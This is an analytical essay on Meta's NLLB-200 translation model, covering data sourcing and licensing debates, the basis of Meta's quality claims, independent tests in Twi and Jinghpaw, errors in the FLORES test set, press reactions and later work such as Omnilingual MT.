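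Many researchers lack the computers to run the largest model, as the team recognised. It has 54.5 billion parameters and, at two bytes per parameter, needs about 109 gigabytes of memory just to load. The team also released smaller versions, and the smallest, with 600 million parameters, needs little more than one gigabyte, so an ordinary laptop can run it. The mined data is much harder to use, because anyone who wants the sentences has to download the crawl files and rebuild the dataset from them. The team itself processed 37.7 petabytes over several months.

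Te Hiku's objection is different because it concerns those who can easily use open data. A company can take what a community has shared, build a product from it and owe the community nothing. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a talk on Te Hiku's work, Mahelona (2022) urges communities to embrace open software and hardware but not to store their data on "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. NLLB's terms are nearly the reverse of this advice. They let any company use the translators' sentences in NLLB-Seed commercially, but prohibit commercial use of the model built partly from those sentences.

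The ban on commercial use stops other large companies from selling NLLB-200, but it also stops a small firm in Addis Ababa or Accra from building a paid service on it. Such a firm is less able to afford to train its own model. Meta, as the licensor, can use the model as it likes. The terms of a licence meant to return value to speakers would have to depend on who the user is and what the speakers get, but those of CC BY-NC depend only on whether the use is commercial.

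### From crawling to contributors and paid partners

Later projects involved speakers more deliberately in producing the data. The Open Language Data Initiative, which the McGill Reporter traces to Wang's community-centred approach, is an open repository where people can add translations of more than 6,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. This set of sentences, as described, closely matches NLLB-Seed. Contributors choose to take part and know what they are contributing to, so their consent is much clearer than that of a writer whose page a crawler has copied. They have less say over what they translate, and the NLLB team had already acknowledged that sentences from English Wikipedia reflect what its editors find relevant and probably miss much of other cultures. A single contributor can also add a language even if its other speakers object.

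In the same article Wang says the work must respect the people behind the languages and avoid "a new form of digital colonialism". Mahelona similarly calls data "the last frontier of colonization" in an article published by 1619 Education. But Wang considers collaboration between universities and large technology companies essential because of the work's cost, and wants it done with care, while Mahelona objects to the companies possessing the data at all, however considerate the researchers are.

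Omnilingual ASR, the speech recognition project to which Wang contributed, went furthest in paying speakers. Keren and colleagues worked with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers, often in remote regions. The team released a dataset of more than 300 languages, with an average of ten hours of transcribed speech in each. However, the system covers over 1,600 languages, and the team also used public datasets and Meta's earlier collections, so the paid recordings account for only part of its coverage.

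Keren and colleagues discuss ownership and sovereignty much earlier and more openly than the NLLB team did. They cite Bird on the danger that outsiders take language data and return nothing of value. They respond that leaving a language out is also a decision, one that keeps its oral archives unsearchable and pushes young speakers towards languages with better tools. They therefore want to collaborate with communities rather than withdraw, and they designed the system so that speakers can add a language themselves with a few recordings and transcripts.

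Payment and local partners meet part of Bird's criticism, since they give something in return. But he proposed speech recognition for contact languages and a different approach for oral vernaculars. If his count of 500 institutional languages is right, he would have approached at least 1,100 of the languages in Omnilingual ASR differently. Being able to add a language also doesn't let speakers keep it out. A paid speaker can agree to make a recording, and a local organisation can agree to recruit speakers, but neither necessarily has the authority to decide for everyone else who speaks the language.

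## Language inclusion and community benefit: Meta's claims and outside reactions

Meta presented NLLB as a project of inclusion, but including a language can mean several things. Coverage means that the software accepts the language. Usable quality means that it translates the language well enough for people to rely on the result. Benefit means that the work leaves speakers better off, for instance because they can study or publish something they otherwise couldn't. Coverage is the easiest to prove, but it guarantees neither usable quality nor benefit.

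In its July 2022 launch announcement, Meta AI made claims about coverage, usable quality and benefit without separating them. It described NLLB-200 as the first single model to translate across 200 languages. It also wrote that widely used tools supported fewer than 25 African languages, many of them poorly, while NLLB-200 supported 55 "with high-quality results". The claims about benefit were mostly predictions. In *New AI Model Translates 200 Languages, Making Technology Accessible to More People* (2022), Meta promised that more people would read in the language they prefer, without going through an intermediary language that often distorts the content. Meta AI also expected the research to support more than 25 billion translations a day on Facebook, Instagram and its other platforms. That figure appears to cover all translation on those platforms, so it doesn't show how many people were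 reading in a language such as Luganda.

### What the 44% measures

The 44% improvement comes from comparing NLLB-200 with DeltaLM, the best earlier system, on FLORES-101, an older test set. Costa-jussà and colleagues used spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that splits text into word pieces the same way for every language. DeltaLM averaged 16.7 and NLLB-200 averaged 24.0, about 44% higher. Because FLORES-101 covers only 101 languages, the comparison leaves out the hundred or so that NLLB-200 added, which were the main point of the project.

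It also gives little weight to English, because 9,900 of the 10,100 translation directions among 101 languages don't involve English. NLLB-200 improved on DeltaLM by about 45% in those directions, but by only 28% from English and 24% into English. These are still large gains for a model that covers twice as many languages.

A relative gain can't show that a translation is good enough to use. A 44% improvement could take a system from 5 BLEU to 7.2, which is probably still gibberish, or from 30 to 43.2, which may be very good. Large percentages are also easier to reach from a low base, so the gains of over 70% that Meta AI reported for some African and Indian languages may partly reflect how bad the earlier systems were. The average gain also hides failures. Slator's *Meta Claims 'Breakthrough' in Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* reported little or no improvement from Armenian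 into English or from French into Wolof.

### The human ratings

The project's human ratings are better evidence of usable quality. Bilingual evaluators scored translations on XSTS, a five-point scale on which 3 is acceptable and meaning counts for more than fluency. Every evaluator also scored a common set of English sentences, which let the team correct for unusually harsh or generous scoring. Costa-jussà and colleagues report a mean of 4.26 over 55 translation directions, with 38 above 4.0. They also report that 52 of 56 directions scored above 3.0, so one of the two totals must be wrong.

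These good scores show that NLLB-200 usually conveyed the meaning in the directions that people checked. But those 55 directions are about 0.14% of the 40,602 the model offers. Eight were into English, 27 out of English and 20 between other languages, so evaluators judged at most 75 languages besides English. Meta AI nevertheless announced that it had measured performance "in each language to confirm that the translations are high quality".

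For most languages, that confirmation has to rest on automatic scores. Across the translation directions that people rated, spBLEU had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings, so it ranks directions in roughly the order that people would. But this correlation doesn't establish what score a Kamba translation needs to be usable. The *Nature* paper is more careful here, and its main text doesn't repeat the claim about 55 African languages.

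### A test in Twi

Hadgu and colleagues tested the claim on one of those languages, Twi, which about nine million people in Ghana speak. NLLB-200 has two codes for it, one labelled "Akan", which is supposed to mean the Asante dialect, and one labelled "Twi", which is supposed to mean the Akuapem dialect. The labels are confused, because both dialects are Twi and both belong to the Akan people. The researchers compared translations under both codes with those from Google Translate and Khaya, a translator from the group Ghana NLP, using a set of everyday sentences, mostly in Asante, and a set of news stories. The scores are in BLEU.

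| Direction and text | Khaya | Google | NLLB, "Akan" code | NLLB, "Twi" code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Twi, everyday | 15.2 | 15.6 | 1.71 | 8.12 |
| English to Twi, news | 8.47 | 8.62 | 6.10 | 7.02 |
| Twi to English, everyday | 29.7 | 28.0 | 6.90 | 2.95 |
| Twi to English, news | 8.30 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 8.38 |

NLLB did very badly on everyday language. When translating into Asante, it scored 1.71 with the code meant for Asante and 8.12 with the code meant for the other dialect. On news, the gap was much smaller, and NLLB beat Khaya from Twi into English with either code, though only narrowly with the other dialect's code.

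There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Hadgu and colleagues tested the smallest NLLB model because it was close in size to Google's compact models. The full model is about 90 times bigger and would presumably have done better. The everyday sentences come from a dataset whose first author is Paul Azunre of Ghana NLP, one of the two critics who build rival systems. Khaya's score fell from 29.7 on everyday sentences to 8.30 on news, which suggests that it suits everyday text unusually well.

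Still, Google has no such connection to the dataset, and its scores on it were close to Khaya's. Testing the smallest version of NLLB is also less unfair than it looks, since that is the one a developer with an ordinary laptop can run. The test shows that "high-quality results" was not a reliable description of what many people would get when they downloaded NLLB. It can't show how Meta's best model handles Twi, let alone the other 54 African languages.

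### Overclaiming and money for local developers

Hadgu and colleagues care about the wording because they think it affects funding. They argue that when a large company announces good translation for 55 African languages, investors and donors conclude that the problem is solved, and small organisations that serve their own communities lose support. Speakers are then left with the company's product even where a local one was better.

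The mechanism is believable, because an investor who can't read Tigrinya can't easily check an announcement from Meta, and a start-up asking for money has to explain why it is still needed. But the researchers give no figures and name no investor who withdrew. In the introduction they write that local organisations "lose resources", but in the conclusion they call reduced investment "one potential outcome". The second, more cautious wording fits the evidence better. To support a stronger claim, they would need evidence such as funding records for African language companies before and after July 2022, and even those would be hard to interpret because investment in technology rises and falls for many other reasons.

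The *Nature* paper came out a year after this criticism, and its main text discusses neither the Twi results nor the funding argument. *Closing the gap*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, repeats the finding that Meta exaggerated what NLLB could do. It seems to rely on the same research, so it shows that the criticism spread but doesn't independently test it.

### Errors in the test set

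All the BLEU scores Meta published on FLORES-200 depend on the dataset's human translations. Costa-jussà and colleagues accepted a language only when independent raters agreed with 90% of its translations. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) checked four languages in FLORES+, the current version of the dataset. One native speaker of each language marked the errors in the first 50 sentences. They found 34 correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and 1 in Jinghpaw, a language of Kachin State in Myanmar.

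Some of the Jinghpaw errors completely lose the original meaning. In one English sentence, the police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because they have to balance the right to protest against the traffic. In the Jinghpaw version, someone tells people to move sideways and organise the houses that are blocking the way. The annotator judged 13 of the 50 sentences unfit for use.

Each language had only one annotator, so a strict one can lower its scores. Many of the South Azerbaijani errors were in spelling, including a missing invisible character between letters, and Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge that writers of the language vary in their spelling. The researchers also had to create their own quality score because the original developers had never fully defined theirs. Asante Twi passes the 90% threshold on one version of the score but gets 70% on the other. Jinghpaw fails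 on both, and it is hard to believe that a second annotator would have passed 45 of its 50 sentences. Taguchi and colleagues also cite 2024 work that found systematic problems in the data for four African languages and proposed corrections.

The choice of sentences causes problems even when the translations are correct. The annotators didn't know how to say "pit stop" in Jinghpaw or a sporting "season" in Twi, and Jinghpaw has no native word for spring because Kachin State doesn't have four seasons. Hadgu and colleagues complained that the names include Trafalgar Square, Harvard Law School and Arthur Guinness but almost nothing local to Ethiopia or Eritrea. A high score on such sentences is weak evidence that a model can translate what Amharic speakers write about. Taguchi and colleagues also showed that copying just the names from the English earns some credit. But the average was only 0.29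 BLEU, apparently on the usual 100-point scale, so this flaw hardly matters.

They then tried NLLB on other Jinghpaw text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 13.95 when it translated FLORES+ into English but only 2.29 on recorded folktales and histories. The researchers conclude that NLLB does poorly on natural language, which is a little too broad. On a small set of 222 dialogue sentences the same model scored 16.66, higher than on FLORES+. (BLEU scores from different test sets aren't strictly comparable anyway.)

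Further training on about 38,000 sentences from the folktales and histories raised the model's score on that kind of text from 2.29 to 12.95 but lowered its FLORES+ score from 13.95 to 5.48. A developer who trusted FLORES+ would have discarded the version that was much better at Jinghpaw stories. The experiment also counts in Meta's favour, because the researchers could do it only by downloading NLLB, which they trained on a single graphics processor.

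### Reactions in *Nature* and the press

The reception in *Nature* in June 2024 was friendlier. The editorial *Two cheers for translator bots* (2024) argued that automated translation could be a lifeline for under-resourced languages, but only if companies engage with the people who speak them. Its online title, *Meta's AI system is a boost to endangered languages* (2024), includes the same condition, "as long as humans aren't forgotten". Adelani (2024), in the commentary *Meta's AI translation model embraces overlooked languages*, called the model a key step towards a solution. David Adelani is well placed to judge, since he led the work on the news stories that Hadgu and colleagues used for Twi. Angela Fan of the NLLB team was one of his many co-authors on that work, so he had some connection with the project. His praise is consistent with the Twi results, because a model can be a real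 advance and still translate everyday Twi badly.

William Lamb, a professor of Gaelic at the University of Edinburgh whom *Nature*'s editors had also interviewed, was blunter in a Euronews article carried by Nordot. He thought that Meta meant well but that its Scottish Gaelic translations were "not very good yet", and he wouldn't encourage anyone to rely on them. This was an expert's impression, not a measurement. He wanted Meta to talk to native speakers, but said this is difficult because most are in their seventies and don't use computers, while younger speakers use the language differently from their grandparents. As an alternative, he suggested that Meta license the BBC's Gaelic material. That would improve the data and, unlike web crawling, would involve asking permission.

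Alberto Bugarín-Diz, a professor of AI at the University of Santiago de Compostela, agreed that specialists should correct the data but disagreed about using the tool. He argued that Meta won't spend money on improving its translations if nobody uses them, so people should use them and keep their weaknesses in mind. He may be right about Meta's incentives, but his advice works much better for readers who know enough Gaelic to spot a mistake than for learners who will learn the mistake.

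Even good translation may not save a threatened language. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) names NLLB as an example of misplaced enthusiasm. Its author, drawing on research in those villages, expects AI to make hardly any difference to communities under pressure to adopt dominant languages. If parents switch languages so that their children can do well at school or find work, a translation tool leaves most of that pressure in place. Some of Meta's own interviewees had made a similar point about English and jobs. This objection is to the hope of reviving languages, since translation can still help a Tigrinya speaker read a medical page even if it does not help preserve Tigrinya.

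### Wikipedia, grants and the UNESCO translator

The best evidence that people use NLLB comes from Wikipedia. To illustrate the need for translation, Meta AI had compared Lingala, with about 3,260 articles for 45 million speakers, to Swedish, with more than 2.5 million articles for 10 million. Costa-jussà and colleagues cite Wikimedia figures showing that, four months after the launch, NLLB was the third most used translation engine among Wikipedia editors and accounted for 3.8% of all published translations. Only 0.13% of the articles translated with it were later deleted, the lowest rate for any engine. It also had the highest share of articles in which editors changed less than 10% of the machine translation.

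The team presents this as impact, and it does show that volunteers chose to use the tool, but it is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Someone has to notice a bad article before it can be deleted, and a small Wikipedia may have only a few active editors. Light editing is just as ambiguous, because the draft may have been excellent, or the editor may have been in a hurry or not fluent enough to spot errors.

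The differences in deletion rates between engines also partly reflect differences between Wikipedia's editing communities. Ten of the languages NLLB served on Wikipedia had previously had no machine translation there. Other engines worked in other languages, which had bigger and perhaps stricter groups of editors. A fair test would ask fluent speakers to judge articles in the same language from different engines, without telling them which engine produced each one.

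Uncorrected translation errors may also spread to the next model, because Meta mines Wikipedia for training data, according to the Euronews article. None of these figures measure readership, so they can't show whether anyone learned something from an article written with NLLB's help.

Meta's direct support for communities was small. At the launch, Meta AI offered non-profit organisations up to $200,000 in grants for practical uses of NLLB-200, or about $1,000 per language. The grants would help those who received them, but they could not make up for a serious loss of investment of the kind Hadgu and colleagues fear. In September 2024, Meta, UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face announced a public translator based on NLLB, according to Meta's *Announcing the Language Technology Partner Program* (2025). The translator makes NLLB easier to use because people don't have to install a model, but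 it doesn't improve the translations.

### Understanding a language and writing it

By 2026 Meta's researchers were themselves distinguishing more sharply between how many languages a model covers and how well it translates them. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) present a family of translation models for more than 1,600 languages. They argue that models like NLLB-200 often interpret text in a low-resource language much better than they generate it. A model trained on related languages can infer roughly what a sentence in Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, means and express it in fluent English. To translate into Tzotzil, however, it has to produce Tzotzil vocabulary and grammar.

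The NLLB team expected the greatest gains in education. Those gains rely on the harder direction of translation, because a student who needs a foreign textbook depends on translation into their own language.

To test understanding, Alastruey and colleagues had the models translate Bible text from 1,560 languages into English and used an automatic score to predict how people would rate the results. They called a language "passable" if the predicted average was above 2.5 out of 5, a lower bar than the 3 that counted as acceptable on the original XSTS scale. NLLB-200 passed in 221 languages, and the best new model, four years later, passed in 440. Only about 150 of the Bible languages were on NLLB-200's list, so it could translate passably from at least 70 that Meta had never claimed to cover. At the researchers' higher bar of 3.5 for "good", the old and new models all passed in about 130. The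 Bible is an odd test because its language is often old and formal and many models have already trained on it.

The other models that the researchers tested wrote clearly better than random in only 300 to 400 languages, while the new ones did so in about 1,200. That is a very low standard, and Alastruey and colleagues admit that no automatic score can judge whether the output in such languages is grammatical or natural. NLLB-200 still compares well with newer models at writing. Averaged over a newer test set of 275 languages, a version with about 3 billion parameters translated from English slightly better than a general-purpose OpenAI model with 120 billion. All the competitors were models that anyone can download, so the comparison doesn't show how the best commercial systems perform.

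Human evaluators have so far rated 57 translation directions, about as many as in the *Nature* paper. The new model averaged 3.38, compared with 2.67 for the strongest competitor in each direction. The gap was widest for translation from larger languages into smaller ones, where the averages were 2.99 and 1.61. Alastruey and colleagues describe the change as a jump from "useless" to "useful" in many directions, though only halfway to really good. Both systems got the lowest possible rating for most sentences in three directions: Spanish into Tzotzil, Purépecha into Spanish, and Hausa into Kanuri (in Arabic script), a language on NLLB's list since 2022.
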